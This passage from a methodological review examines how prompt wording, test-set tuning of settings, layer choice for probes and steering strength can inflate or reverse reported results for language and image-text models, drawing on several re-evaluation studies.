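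Sensitivity to the prompt also differs a good deal between models of the same generation. In *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), six models assigned scores under 58 prompts. Scores from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 agreed with a reference standard to a similar degree under every prompt, while those from Gemma3, Llama 4 Scout and Magistral agreed much better under some groups of prompts than under the rest.

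The rankings of small specialised models seem especially easy to change by changing the prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, on 11 tasks with about 40 prompts each. With the right prompts, any of the six could come first, even a model that ranked last with the default prompts. The largest had 0.6 billion weights, and larger models may behave differently.

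There is less evidence about decoding because many of these studies fix it. Vaccaro did not vary it, and Hua and colleagues always took the most likely next token. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) compared that method with random sampling for three code-writing models. The share of programs that passed their tests changed by at most 1.8 percentage points, which was not significant. Switching the output format between a marked block and raw text changed the pass rate by up to 84 points. A difference that large probably reflects how the scoring program extracts the code, as Hua and colleagues would expect.

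### Statistical conclusions from model-made labels

Individual answers matter most when researchers use a model to label texts and then run statistics on the labels. A comparison of two parties' manifestos may still be valid if the model mislabels sentences from both equally often. But if it mislabels one party's sentences more often, the parties can appear to differ when they don't, even if the model's overall accuracy is high.

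Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as judging whether a sentence from a British manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. Of the 199 prompts, 178 were zero-shot. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, first with human labels and then with the labels from every configuration. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels at the usual 5% significance level.

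GPT-4o, the best model in the study, produced false positives for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, the model's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Baumann and colleagues average the error rates for the two groups of hypotheses, which gives an overall risk of 31% for GPT-4o and about 50% for the smallest models. The risk was as low as 5% for detecting humour and above 65% for some models on tasks such as classifying political ideology.

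These errors occur when a researcher picks a configuration at random. A researcher who searches for a particular result can reach a wrong conclusion far more often. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no difference, at least one configuration produced a false positive. Where there was a difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. Even with only the seven best models, some configuration produced a false positive 69.7% of the time and missed an effect 68.1% of the time.

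The seven models offered at least 35 configurations per task, each with a false-positive rate of about 27%. Four independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one false positive 72% of the time, so the configurations evidently made many of the same errors. Searching among good models therefore produces false positives less often than the number of configurations suggests, but still often enough to mislead.

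The study also found that prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the variation in error that its statistical model could explain. This does not necessarily contradict the claim that a few paraphrases can produce almost any result. The analysis covered only two features of the prompts, whether they contained examples and how detailed they were. It also adjusted separately for labelling accuracy, and a good prompt would reduce error mostly by improving that accuracy. In addition, a feature that has little effect on average can still change the conclusion about a particular hypothesis.

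Some of these errors are less serious than they sound, because the human labels are themselves a sample, and a result that just misses significance with them may just reach it with a model's labels. Near the significance threshold, the false-positive rate approached 70%. Baumann and colleagues also found substantial error rates far from it, so borderline cases explain only part of the problem.

### Choices that change who wins

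Many papers use a zero-shot score to claim that a new method beats its rivals, but a prompt that suits one model better than another can determine the result. *Hyper3-CLIP* (Mahmood, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case. Its model, which matches images with text, classifies a picture zero-shot by comparing it with a short phrase for each possible class and picking the closest match. The researcher creates each phrase by inserting the class name into a template.

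For three datasets of foods, birds and flowers, Mahmood and colleagues compared the terse templates inherited from earlier work (such as "flowers : {}") with the common "a photo of a {}." They tried both on their own model and two existing ones, and left the prompts for 13 other datasets unchanged.

| Model | Three datasets, inherited templates | Three datasets, photo template | All 16, inherited templates | All 16, photo template for three |
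| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyCoCLIP | 33.1% | 35.9% | 44.8% | 45.3% |
| UNCHA | 33.9% | 37.9% | 46.7% | 47.4% |
| Hyper3-CLIP | 3.3% | 42.1% | 40.6% | 47.8% |

The new template raised Hyper3-CLIP's score by 39 points on the three datasets and moved it from last to first in the 16-dataset average. UNCHA still leads slightly on the 13 unchanged datasets, 49.6% to 49.2%, so Hyper3-CLIP's overall win depends on the three where the prompt changed. The photo template is a reasonable choice, and Mahmood and colleagues applied it to every model and published both sets of results. They suggest that their model handles terse phrases badly because it was trained on longer ones. If they had published only the last column, readers would have seen a narrow win but not the model's collapse with the original prompts.

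Rankings can change even when the models' outputs stay the same. Lu and colleagues froze the predictions of systems that extract relations between people, places and other entities from documents, and changed only the evaluation rules. They compared pairs of systems by how much performance fell when a relation spanned more than one sentence. The order flipped in 13 of 57 checks. Ten flips came from replacing each system's own decision threshold with a fixed one, three from a corrected set of labels, and none from changing the scoring formula.

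The threshold mattered so much because the systems' raw scores are on different scales. For one family of systems, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 lowered F1, a measure that penalizes both missed relations and false alarms, by 47 to 61 points. Published papers also differ in how they set the threshold. Of the ten that Lu and colleagues could classify, seven used adaptive or learned thresholds, one used a fixed threshold, and two did not report which kind they used.

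The scoring formula did matter in machine translation. BLEU counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. Among the 120 possible pairs of 16 systems, switching from BLEU to a similar measure based on characters reversed the ranking of 3 pairs, and switching to one based on a language model's representations reversed 10.

If system A leads system B by δ, and a new rule moves A's score by a and B's by b, their order cannot flip when δ is greater than |a| + |b|. Flips were concentrated among nearly tied systems. In one set of 45 systems, corrected labels reversed the order of 88 of 990 pairs, and in 40 of those 88 the two systems were within half a point of each other.

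Lu and colleagues registered a plan on 3 October 2026, but they later amended it 147 times and classify the count of flips as exploratory. The 13 flips aren't independent, since ten of them come from the threshold and involve the same switch. The relation-extraction results come mostly from retrained versions of the published systems. None of this undermines the basic finding, because the predictions did not change between evaluations.

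### From possible selection to actual selection

These experiments show the range of results a selective reporter could choose from, but not how often researchers report selectively. Baumann and colleagues weighted every configuration equally in their averages because they did not want to guess which ones researchers prefer. But researchers tend to use a few popular models, and OpenAI's GPT models appeared in over 80% of the 93 papers on labelling they reviewed. The error rate in practice could therefore be higher or lower than their average.

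In their review, 48 of the 85 papers that recommended using language models for labelling disregarded validation of the model. That makes selection hard to detect, but it isn't evidence that selection took place. A researcher who ran one reasonable configuration could publish the same description of methods as one who kept the best of 90. Telling them apart would require records of the unpublished runs, or repeating the work with settings chosen without looking at the test scores.

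## Re-runs of few-shot and training-free methods without extra labels

Several groups have re-run published methods without the labelled data that the original researchers used to choose the settings. Perez and colleagues did this for language models in 2021. They suspected that the models seemed so good at learning from a handful of examples partly because researchers had tuned the prompts on many more examples.

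Perez and colleagues separated three situations that papers had all called few-shot. In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher has data from many other tasks and can use it to decide how the method should learn. In tuned few-shot learning, the model learns from a few examples of one task, but the researcher also has a large labelled validation set from that task for choosing the prompt and other settings. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the few examples. Perez and colleagues classed GPT-3's results as tuned because Brown and colleagues had compared prompts by their accuracy on validation data.

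### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Their main experiment tested recall of 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. The model had to complete a sentence like "The birthplace of Dante was". Each kind of fact had an average of 12 candidate prompts, some written by hand and others paraphrased or collected from Wikipedia. The nine models ranged from 82 million weights to 175 billion, the size of the largest GPT-3. Each prompt included five solved examples, and the researchers had to use the same five to choose among the prompts.

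They tried two criteria for choosing a prompt. For cross-validation, they left out each example in turn and measured the probability the model gave to its answer with the other four in the prompt. For minimum description length, the model predicted each example's answer using only the examples before it, and they chose the prompt under which it could compress the answers most. Both criteria use probabilities because scoring five answers only as right or wrong would leave many prompts tied.

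The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 percentage points below the best prompt. They were better than a random pick but closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for chance. A smaller model with its best prompt often beat a larger model with a prompt chosen using five examples.

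Perez and colleagues also re-ran ADAPET, then a leading few-shot method. Its developers had used validation data to choose the prompt, the stopping point for training and other settings. Without that data, ADAPET's performance on eight tasks fell by 2% to 10%.

The gap of 5 to 7 points combines a gain from labels with selection optimism, because the "best prompt" was an oracle setting, chosen for having the highest accuracy on the test items. The published figures imply that it led the average prompt by 6 to 12 points. For a lead of 8 points, with 120 test items per kind of fact and an accuracy of about 30%, the formulas for the luckiest of several configurations give about one point of luck if the prompts' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about three points if it is 0.5. Most of the gap was therefore probably a gain from labels. The best prompt really was better, but a user with five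 examples had little chance of finding it.

These models date from 2020 or earlier. Hua and colleagues found that newer models are much less sensitive to prompt wording when a judge scores the answers, so choosing a prompt using five examples may lose less accuracy today.

### Tip-Adapter and its two weights

Several later re-runs concern CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Like Hyper3-CLIP, it classifies a picture zero-shot by picking the class whose phrase matches best. It finds the best match by comparing lists of numbers called embeddings. A user with a few labelled pictures of each class can use them as evidence too.

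Tip-Adapter, from 2022, does this without training. It gives each class the score

α × (similarity to the class's labelled pictures) + (similarity to the class's phrase).

The weight α sets how much the labelled pictures count, and the method reduces to zero-shot CLIP when α = 0. The setting β, in the first term, controls how quickly a labelled picture's influence falls as its similarity to the new picture decreases.

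In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2023) examined how the developers had set these weights. The Tip-Adapter paper didn't explain it, but the published code searched for good values, using the test data for ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and a large validation set for the other datasets. The search range also depended on the dataset. For ImageNet, α ran from 1.17 to 7, and for a set of flower pictures it ran from 10 to 50. These ranges don't overlap, so someone apparently knew beforehand roughly where the good values lay.

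CLIP-Adapter, a related method that trains a small extra network, was tuned in a similar way to Tip-Adapter. According to its paper, the developers tried several hyperparameter values for each dataset and "report the best performance among all searching spaces". Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues could reproduce its results only by searching for those values on the test set.

They then ran each of these methods on 11 datasets with one fixed configuration per method and no validation data. They compared them with a linear probe, which learns one list of weights per class from the labelled pictures. They also introduced CLAP, a linear probe that penalizes moving a class's weights away from its phrase. CLAP sets the strength of this penalty from the labelled pictures. The table gives average accuracy by number of labelled pictures per class.

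| Method | 1 picture | 4 pictures | 16 pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 57.7% | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| Tip-Adapter, training-free version | 58.9% | 61.5% | 64.6% |
| CLIP-Adapter | 58.4% | 66.2% | 73.4% |
| Linear probe | 61.3% | 68.0% | 74.4% |
| CLAP | 62.8% | 69.1% | 74.6% |

The plain linear probe beat both adapters at every size. Earlier papers had dismissed it as weak after starting its weights at random. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues instead started them at the embeddings of the class phrases, as the adapters did. With one image per class, that change alone raised the probe's score from 30.4% to 61.3%. Some of the adapters' published advantage therefore came from a poorly initialized baseline.

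The comparison probably understates how well Tip-Adapter can perform, though. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues set α and β to 1, which Tip-Adapter's developers had recommended as a starting point for tuning. That α is below both ranges mentioned above. CLIP also multiplies the similarity to the phrase by a factor of up to 100, so at α = 1 the labelled pictures have little effect on the prediction. The table shows results with the default values, and a user who chose the values carefully might get better results from the same pictures.

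Another of their experiments avoids this objection. They used one dataset's test labels to find the best settings for it, then applied those settings to another dataset. The adapters then fell as much as 21% behind the linear probe, even though each configuration had worked well on the dataset it was chosen for.

CLAP's own design involved some such choices. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues update its penalties only once because further updates seemed to overfit in their experiments. But they used one configuration for all datasets and numbers of pictures, which leaves much less room for tuning than a separate search on each dataset.

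### One ratio in 4,800 combinations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is*, published the largest of these re-runs in August 2026. They studied methods that represent each class by a blend of two embeddings:

λ × (average of the class's labelled pictures) + (1 − λ) × (the class's phrase).

The method assigns a new picture to the class whose blend is most similar to it. The ratio λ works much like Tip-Adapter's α, and researchers usually tune it on labelled data beyond the few examples. Li and colleagues tested combinations of ten datasets, five image-text models, five settings for the number of pictures per class, five random draws of those pictures and four sets of prompts. They dropped combinations with too few pictures, which left 4,800. For each, they found the oracle ratio and measured how much less accurate other values of λ were.

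One candidate came from theory. The average of a few pictures is a noisy estimate of the class's true centre, while the phrase has no noise but sits in a somewhat wrong place. If g² is the squared distance from the phrase to the true centre and v is the expected squared error of the picture average, the blend lies closest to the centre on average when

λ = g² / (g² + v).

Both quantities can be estimated from the labelled pictures, so the formula needs no validation data. But its accuracy was 8.5 points below that of the oracle ratio. It set λ to 0.96 on average, which gave the phrases almost no weight, while the oracle ratio averaged 0.33.

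The formula fails partly because CLIP places pictures and phrases in separate regions, so all the phrases are displaced from their pictures in roughly the same direction. This shared displacement made up 78% of the squared distance. It has little effect on which class is nearest, but the formula treats it as error in the phrases. When Li and colleagues subtracted it in a subset of the combinations, the shortfall shrank from 9.7 points to 7.2, so the displacement explains only about a quarter of the shortfall. They had also predicted a larger shortfall for models with a larger shared displacement, but reported the opposite.

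Li and colleagues got far better results with a simpler estimate. They removed each labelled picture in turn from its class average and checked whether the blend still classified it correctly. They tried 101 values of λ and kept the one that gave the most correct answers. With this leave-one-out ratio, accuracy was on average within 0.9 points of the oracle's. They concluded that researchers who had tuned such ratios on test or validation labels could have obtained their numbers legitimately.

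Leave-one-out selection had worked poorly for Perez and colleagues, who had only five examples to judge by. A dataset with 100 classes and two pictures of each provides 200 examples. Accuracy also barely changes over a wide range of λ, so choosing a value slightly off the best one lowers accuracy very little.

Both luck and the use of labels contribute to the remaining gap. These test sets hold between 1,880 and 34,805 pictures, and neighbouring values of λ classify nearly all of them the same way, so choosing λ on the test labels probably inflates the oracle's score by a few tenths of a point at most. The inflation becomes visible when more values are fitted. Li and colleagues also fitted a separate ratio for every class on the test labels, which appeared to score 1.5 points higher than the single oracle ratio. When they fitted the per-class ratios on half of the test set and scored them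 on the other half, they did 0.5 points worse than the single ratio.

Linear probes that used no validation data beat even the oracle ratio. CLAP was ahead by 1.9 points on average (95% interval 0.9 to 3.0), and LP++, a probe that computes its training step sizes from the data, was ahead by 1.5 points (0.3 to 2.6). A paper that tunes λ on test labels and reports a gain over an older blend may therefore have improved a kind of classifier that a simple probe already beats.

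This conclusion applies to blends that use one ratio for all classes, which Li and colleagues built themselves. They also ran Tip-Adapter, which falls slightly outside that definition, with α and β tuned on the test set. For 2 to 16 images per class, Tip-Adapter averaged 72.1% and CLAP averaged 75.2%. On SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model, CLAP still beat the oracle ratio by 1.3 points, but LP++ had no clear advantage.

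### What validation labels were worth to a training-free method

The same study shows that the value of extra labels can depend on how many the user already has. *A Hard-to-Beat Baseline for Training-Free CLIP-Based Adaptation* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier based on Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA). The classifier assumes that each class's pictures form a bell-shaped cloud around their average and computes the boundaries between classes by formula. The method then adds this classifier's scores, multiplied by a weight α, to those of zero-shot CLIP. It requires no training, but according to the paper, α was chosen by searching values from 0.0001 to 100 on a validation set.

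Li and colleagues compared that search with two alternatives, a fixed α of 1 and a leave-one-out choice.

| Labelled pictures per class | α fixed at 1 | α by leave-one-out | α from validation set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.8% | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 69.0% | 70.8% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 75.7% | 75.7% | 76.8% |
| 16 | 79.2% | 79.0% | 79.5% |

Choosing the value on the validation set made little difference with 16 pictures per class, but with two it gained 12.4 points over the fixed value. Leave-one-out recovered only about half of that gain. People are most likely to want a training-free method when they have very few labels, which is also when the published recipe depended most on validation labels they wouldn't have.

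The top row may exaggerate the gaps because Li and colleagues' main runs left out the altered copies of the labelled pictures that the original recipe also uses. In a separate check, adding these copies raised GDA's accuracy by about 4 points with two pictures per class.

### Methods that adapt to the test pictures

Test-time adaptation needs no labelled pictures, because it adjusts the model's predictions using the unlabelled pictures that the model has to classify. TPT, an early method, makes altered copies of a test picture and keeps those on which CLIP is most confident. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt so that the combined prediction for those copies becomes more certain. The developer still has to choose the number of copies, the confidence filter and the size of the adjustment, and comparing these choices directly means measuring accuracy, which requires labels.

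Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, re-ran 15 of these methods on 15 datasets. Many earlier papers had copied baseline scores from other papers, which had used different copies of the model, different prompts or different test procedures. Sheng and colleagues gave every method the same models and the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The eight methods that treat each picture separately received the same 64 versions of each picture. The other seven, which learn from the pictures they have already seen, received the pictures in the same order.

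With an older version of CLIP, zero-shot accuracy on ten specialised datasets averaged 55.8%, and TPT raised it to 57.8%. Six later methods that also treat each picture separately all scored below TPT, between 55.8% and 57.4%. Methods that learn from earlier pictures did somewhat better, and the best reached 59.4%.

The gains were larger in some other conditions. With SigLIP, a different image-text model, three later methods improved accuracy on ImageNet and its variants by 4.0 to 4.5 points, while TPT added 0.9. But on the specialised datasets, all the later methods scored below zero-shot SigLIP.

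Sheng and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers had recommended. Their study therefore removes the unfair comparisons between papers, but not any benefit that the developers got from tuning on these familiar datasets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varied only one such setting, the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. Results at the best and worst values differed by 5.3 points for TPT and by 7.1 points for TPS, a method that adjusts the class embeddings directly. Few people would defend the worst value, so the realistic range is smaller. But TPT's average gain over zero-shot CLIP on four variants of ImageNet was only 2.7 points in the same study. Huang and colleagues call it unrealistic to tune such settings for each task.

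The two re-evaluations don't fully agree. On the same ten specialised datasets, the method OnZeta scored 0.2 points below TPT in Sheng and colleagues' main comparison and 4.4 points above it in Huang and colleagues' study. The studies used different versions of CLIP, and other details of their procedures may also have differed. Re-running a method also involves choosing a configuration, and a reader who saw only one of these results would think the ranking was more certain than it is.

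### A temperature setting in a current zero-shot paper

*CARPRT* (2026), a recent example, combines 247 prompt templates for classifying pictures with CLIP and similar models. It gives each template a different weight for each class, since a template such as "An aerial view of" suits airports better than apples. For each template, it predicts the class of every unlabelled picture and averages the similarity scores of the pictures assigned to each class. It then converts these averages into weights. A temperature setting, τ, controls how unequal the weights are, from concentrated on a few templates at low values to nearly equal at high values.

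The paper supports its choice of τ with accuracy scores and calls 1.0 "a stable choice across tasks". According to an appendix, however, the experiments used 1.0 only for the specialised datasets and 1.5 for ImageNet and its variants. A user with new unlabelled images would have no obvious way to choose between them.

With one version of CLIP, the method averaged 67.5% over 11 datasets, compared with 65.1% for the best earlier way of weighting templates. On several datasets it gained 3 points or more, which a change in temperature seems unlikely to explain. But on ImageNet, where the temperature τ was 1.5, it led by 0.3 points. ImageNet is large enough that this lead isn't necessarily due to chance, but it might depend on the temperature. Running ImageNet again with τ at 1.0 would show whether it does.

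The rival method also ran without one of its original steps, which requires a large external collection of images. The paper justifies this by limiting every method to unlabelled test data. The rule is defensible, but another researcher could have kept the step.

### What a re-run can establish

A re-run measures how much performance a method loses without the developers' labels, but the loss depends on what replaces them. For GDA with two pictures per class, it was 12.4 points with a fixed weight and 5.6 with leave-one-out. A critic trying to show that a method depends on hidden tuning can therefore increase the loss by picking a poor default, while a defender can try to reduce it by looking for a better rule. Li and colleagues suggest that papers report the oracle value of a setting such as this weight next to the chosen value, so readers can see how much the choice could have mattered.

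Re-runs also can't remove the influence of labels on a method's design. Perez and colleagues noted that some few-shot papers claimed to have set everything by an educated guess, yet proposed quite elaborate algorithms. They thought it unlikely that anyone had developed these without looking at validation scores. Fixing α at 1 doesn't account for the many earlier versions that developers may have tried and dropped.

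A method that does much worse in a re-run can still be useful. Its developers can reply that many users have some labelled data, and that a method may use it as long as the paper says so. This seems right, and Wang, Liang and colleagues did declare their search. But a rival method should then get the same labels. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues made such a comparison, in which the other methods used up to four extra pictures per class to choose their settings, while the linear probes trained on those pictures.

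With one training picture per class and one extra for choosing settings, the plain probe scored 64.9%, CLAP scored 66.1%, and the best of the other methods scored 64.7%. With 16 training pictures and four extra, both probes scored about 75%, and a method that retrains part of the model scored 77.1%. A user with 20 labelled pictures per class would therefore have been wise to use four of them to choose settings.

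## Choosing layers, steering strengths and thresholds

Methods that read or change a model's activations require choosing a layer, and researchers usually find a good one by trying every layer. Many studies use probes to find where in a model some property becomes readable. The researcher runs every labelled item through the model without changing its weights and records the activations at each layer. For each layer, the researcher averages each item's activations over its tokens, rescales the averages, fits a probe on the training items and scores it on the test items. The researcher then plots the scores against depth.

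If a researcher probes 12 layers and reports only the highest score, that score is the best of 12. Picking the best layer on test data also biases any comparison with the model's last layer. The last layer is one of the candidates, so the highest score can't be lower than the last layer's. The researcher will therefore nearly always find that some earlier layer beats the last one, even if none really does.

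### How far the peak is inflated

Jeon and colleagues ran six models of brain-wave (EEG) recordings on three datasets, once with trained weights and once with random ones, which gave 36 cases. The gap between the layer tuned on test data and the layer tuned on validation data averaged 0.034, and the largest was 0.191.

When the layer was chosen on test data, an earlier layer beat the output in 33 of the 36 cases. In nine of them, a layer chosen on validation data did worse than the output by more than 0.01. For the LuMamba model on one dataset, switching from test to validation data turned an advantage of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

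An advantage for an earlier layer remained in 11 cases. Some of these advantages are small enough to be noise, and five occurred in untrained networks, so training could not have caused them. The largest was 0.202, in a model the researchers had built themselves. The advantage was still 0.183 when the same model had random weights, so most of the effect came from the model's architecture.

The gaps varied widely between datasets. The averages below come from each case's published results. The middle row uses accuracy, and the other two use AUROC.

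| Task | Test data (five-second windows) | Average gap | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the person have Alzheimer's disease? | 159, from four people | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Which of four movements is the person imagining? | 1,152, from two people | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Which of two movements is the person imagining? | 2,600, from the same people as the training data | 0.011 | 0.041 |

Ordinary sampling error can't explain the first row. If the 159 windows were independent and evenly split between the two groups, an AUROC of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.025. The best of 12 equally good layers would then score about 0.04 too high if their errors were independent, and about 0.02 too high if the errors had a correlation of 0.8.

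The more likely explanation is that all the windows from one person share a diagnosis, so a layer's test score depends mostly on how it ranks four people. A layer that ranks the people in the validation set well may rank those four badly. This is an inference, but it fits the second row, where the gap is small even though the test set has only two people, each of whom supplied windows for all four movements. The probes on that task were also barely better than guessing (28% to 34% accuracy, with chance at 25%), which left little room for scores to differ between layers.

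Choosing the best-scoring layer can inflate results much less in language models. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could recover facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They divided each of their 11 tasks, which had about 800 examples apiece, into three parts so that no word appeared in more than one. For each part, they chose whichever of 12 layers had the highest average score on the other two parts. The highest score at any layer exceeded the score obtained this way by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Before running the final analysis, they had committed to restating their earlier results if this excess averaged more than 0.03 and grew with the model's depth, but it did neither.

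The value 0.019 is an average over 16 models, so it isn't comparable to the EEG study's single worst case of 0.191. When it is compared with the averages in the table, only the Alzheimer's data stand out. The number of layers probably matters little here, because Jeon and colleagues probed 12 stages of their model, the same number as in the language models, and the inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates.

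The amount of independent data probably explains most of the difference. Each of the 800 examples served as a test item once, and different words are much closer to independent than repeated recordings of one patient. At an accuracy of 90% and an error correlation of 0.8, the formula for the luckiest of 12 layers gives an inflation of about 0.008, which is within the range that Acharya and colleagues found.

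The spread in accuracy between layers may also have kept the excess small. A layer that is far ahead will come out best on any reasonable sample, and when many layers are nearly perfect, choosing the wrong one barely lowers accuracy. In the largest models, the probes identified the last letter 99% to 100% of the time. The excess may be slightly understated, though, because the probes used to choose the layer for each part had been trained partly on that same part.

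The choice of layer can be unstable even when it is based on validation data. For one EEG model on the Alzheimer's data, two layers had nearly the same validation score, and two runs of the analysis selected different ones. The trained model's advantage over its untrained counterpart was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other.

### Held-out data that point to the wrong layer

A held-out set can also mislead for reasons other than luck. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, studied a step in automatic fact-checking where a language model splits a passage into separate claims. If the passage gives a wrong year, the model may instead write the year it learned in training. Yen altered a year in each of 176 short biographies and tested whether a probe could detect these substitutions without labelled examples of them.

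The probe was trained on NQ-Swap, an existing dataset in which each example has two versions, one where the passage agrees with what the model remembers and one where a wrong answer has been swapped in. Yen first split the data at random, which often put one version in the training set and the other in the held-out set. The held-out version was then nearly identical to a training example but had the opposite label.

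Such near-duplicates usually raise held-out accuracy, because the probe has in effect been trained on the answer. Here they lowered it to 24% at layer 8, when guessing would give 50%. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised layer 8's accuracy to 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. Held-out accuracy under the first split was useless for choosing a layer, because it partly measured how similar each layer's activations were for the two versions.

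Even with the corrected split, the layer that worked best on the held-out NQ-Swap items was not the one that worked best on a new task. Held-out accuracy was higher at layer 20 (88%) than at layer 28 (82%). But when Yen used the probes to separate restored years from copied ones in 170 claims from the biographies, layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.63 and layer 28 had 0.98. Across the 21 layers Yen compared, the reported AUROC for the same zero-shot probe could have been anywhere from 0.28 to 0.98.

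Reporting only the 0.98 would overstate the evidence that the two kinds of conflict look alike inside the model. For comparison, Yen scored the same claims along random directions in the activations. At layer 28, the middle 95% of these directions had AUROCs from 0.09 to 0.91. The two groups of claims evidently differ in so many ways that a random direction can often separate them. If each layer's probe were an independent random direction, at least one of the 21 would exceed the top of its layer's 95% range about 41% of the time.

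After a correction for testing 21 layers, only layer 28 beat the random directions, and only under two of the three methods Yen used to draw them. The search over layers weakens the interpretation of layer 28's high score, because some layer was fairly likely to score well even if the probe had learned nothing relevant. Repeating the experiment wouldn't have exposed this problem. When Yen had the model split the biographies again five times, the AUROC at layer 28 barely changed. The high score holds up on fresh claims of the same kind, so it isn't selection optimism in the usual sense.

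### Searching over layer and strength together

Steering requires choosing a strength as well as a layer, and moving the intervention by a few layers can change a result substantially. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations for one of them, and asked the model to identify that sentence. It answered correctly 89.6% of the time with the vector at layer 0, but only 37.7% of the time at layer 6 with the same relative strength. Guessing would give 11.1%. They disclosed that they chose layer 0 after a wider sweep. A team that had tried only layer 6 would have reported a much weaker ability.

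The usual remedy is to search layers and strengths together. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, ran such a search for five behaviours, including flattery and a preference for quick rewards, in three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. At each layer, they averaged the activations for responses that showed the behaviour, subtracted the average for responses that didn't, and used the difference as the steering vector. They tried 22 layers at five strengths each, a total of 110 steered runs for each behaviour in each model.

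They chose the best of 110 combinations on 50 validation questions and reported its accuracy on 50 others. Using separate questions matters with so many candidates. If all 110 were equally good, with a true accuracy of 80% and errors correlated at 0.8 between combinations, the winner's validation score would be about 6 points too high.

Their aim was to avoid most of these runs by predicting which layers would work. For each layer, they took the activations they had already collected and projected them onto the line through the two averages, so that every response became a single number. They then computed

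d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2),

where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two groups on the line and s₊² and s₋² are their variances. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap. Computing it requires no steering, so the researcher can steer only at the layer with the highest d′ (5 runs) or at the top three (15 runs).

The table shows what share of the full search's improvement these shortcuts recovered, as a median over behaviours and models. In the free-text experiments, a second language model scored the steered responses.

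| Source of the steering vector | Layer with the highest d′ | Best of the top three layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice answers | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Some results were poor despite these medians. For hallucination in Llama-3.1-8B, the full search raised multiple-choice accuracy from 36% to 80%, while the layer with the highest d′ reached only 48%. The shortcut still needs labels, since Hundia and colleagues used validation data to choose the strength and to pick among the top three layers.

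For free text, they also set a fluency cut-off. Strong steering often produces gibberish, which the judge may mistake for the target behaviour, so they discarded any combination of layer and strength unless more than 28 of 32 responses were reasonably fluent. They believe nearby cut-offs would have excluded much the same combinations, but did not test this formally.

*TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing layers without validation data. The method also starts from pairs of contrasting responses. It rescales the activations and treats the difference within each pair as a point in space. A layer's score is the length of the shortest network of lines connecting all the points, so layers where the pairs differ in varied ways score highest.

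This nearly contradicts the reasoning behind d′. If individual examples vary more around the same group averages, the groups overlap more and d′ falls, but the network gets longer. Nguyen and colleagues proved that in this case their score and a close relative of d′ move in opposite directions.

Nguyen's team also found less support for choosing a layer by how well it separates the groups. They steered five models towards six personality traits and measured the probability of the desired answer. When they chose a single layer this way, the probability averaged 76.5% over the five models, about the same as for a layer picked at random (76.6%). Hundia and colleagues got much better results from a similar measure, perhaps because they left out the earliest layers and tuned the strength at each remaining layer, while Nguyen's team kept it at 1.

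TopoSteer raised the average probability across budgets of one, two or three layers from 75.3% without steering to 78.9%. A rival method that tests candidate layers on labelled prompts reached 81.3%, so TopoSteer achieved about 60% of the rival's improvement. The comparison is loose because the rival picks different layers for each input.

A method that needs no validation data can still leave its user with choices. Nguyen and colleagues tested two versions of TopoSteer, the main one and a variant that scales every difference to the same length before measuring the network. With three layers in Qwen-3B, the main version scored 61.1%, the variant 79.7%, and the model without steering 64.3%. Nguyen and colleagues report that TopoSteer beat an earlier layer-selection method in 10 of 15 comparisons, with one tie, but that count is for the variant. The main version won seven, tied one and lost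 seven. Some of the improvements they highlight come from the main version and others from the variant. A user without labelled data would have to pick a version without knowing which suits the model.

### Cut-offs that carry over and cut-offs that don't

Choosing a cut-off on labelled data sometimes makes almost no difference. In *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a training-free method with two cut-offs. The model first answers a question directly, and its confidence is the probability of the least likely token in the answer. If the confidence reaches the first cut-off, the answer stands. Otherwise, the model writes and answers five smaller questions, then retries the original question with different pairs of them as context. The most confident new answer replaces the original only if its confidence is higher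 by at least the second cut-off.

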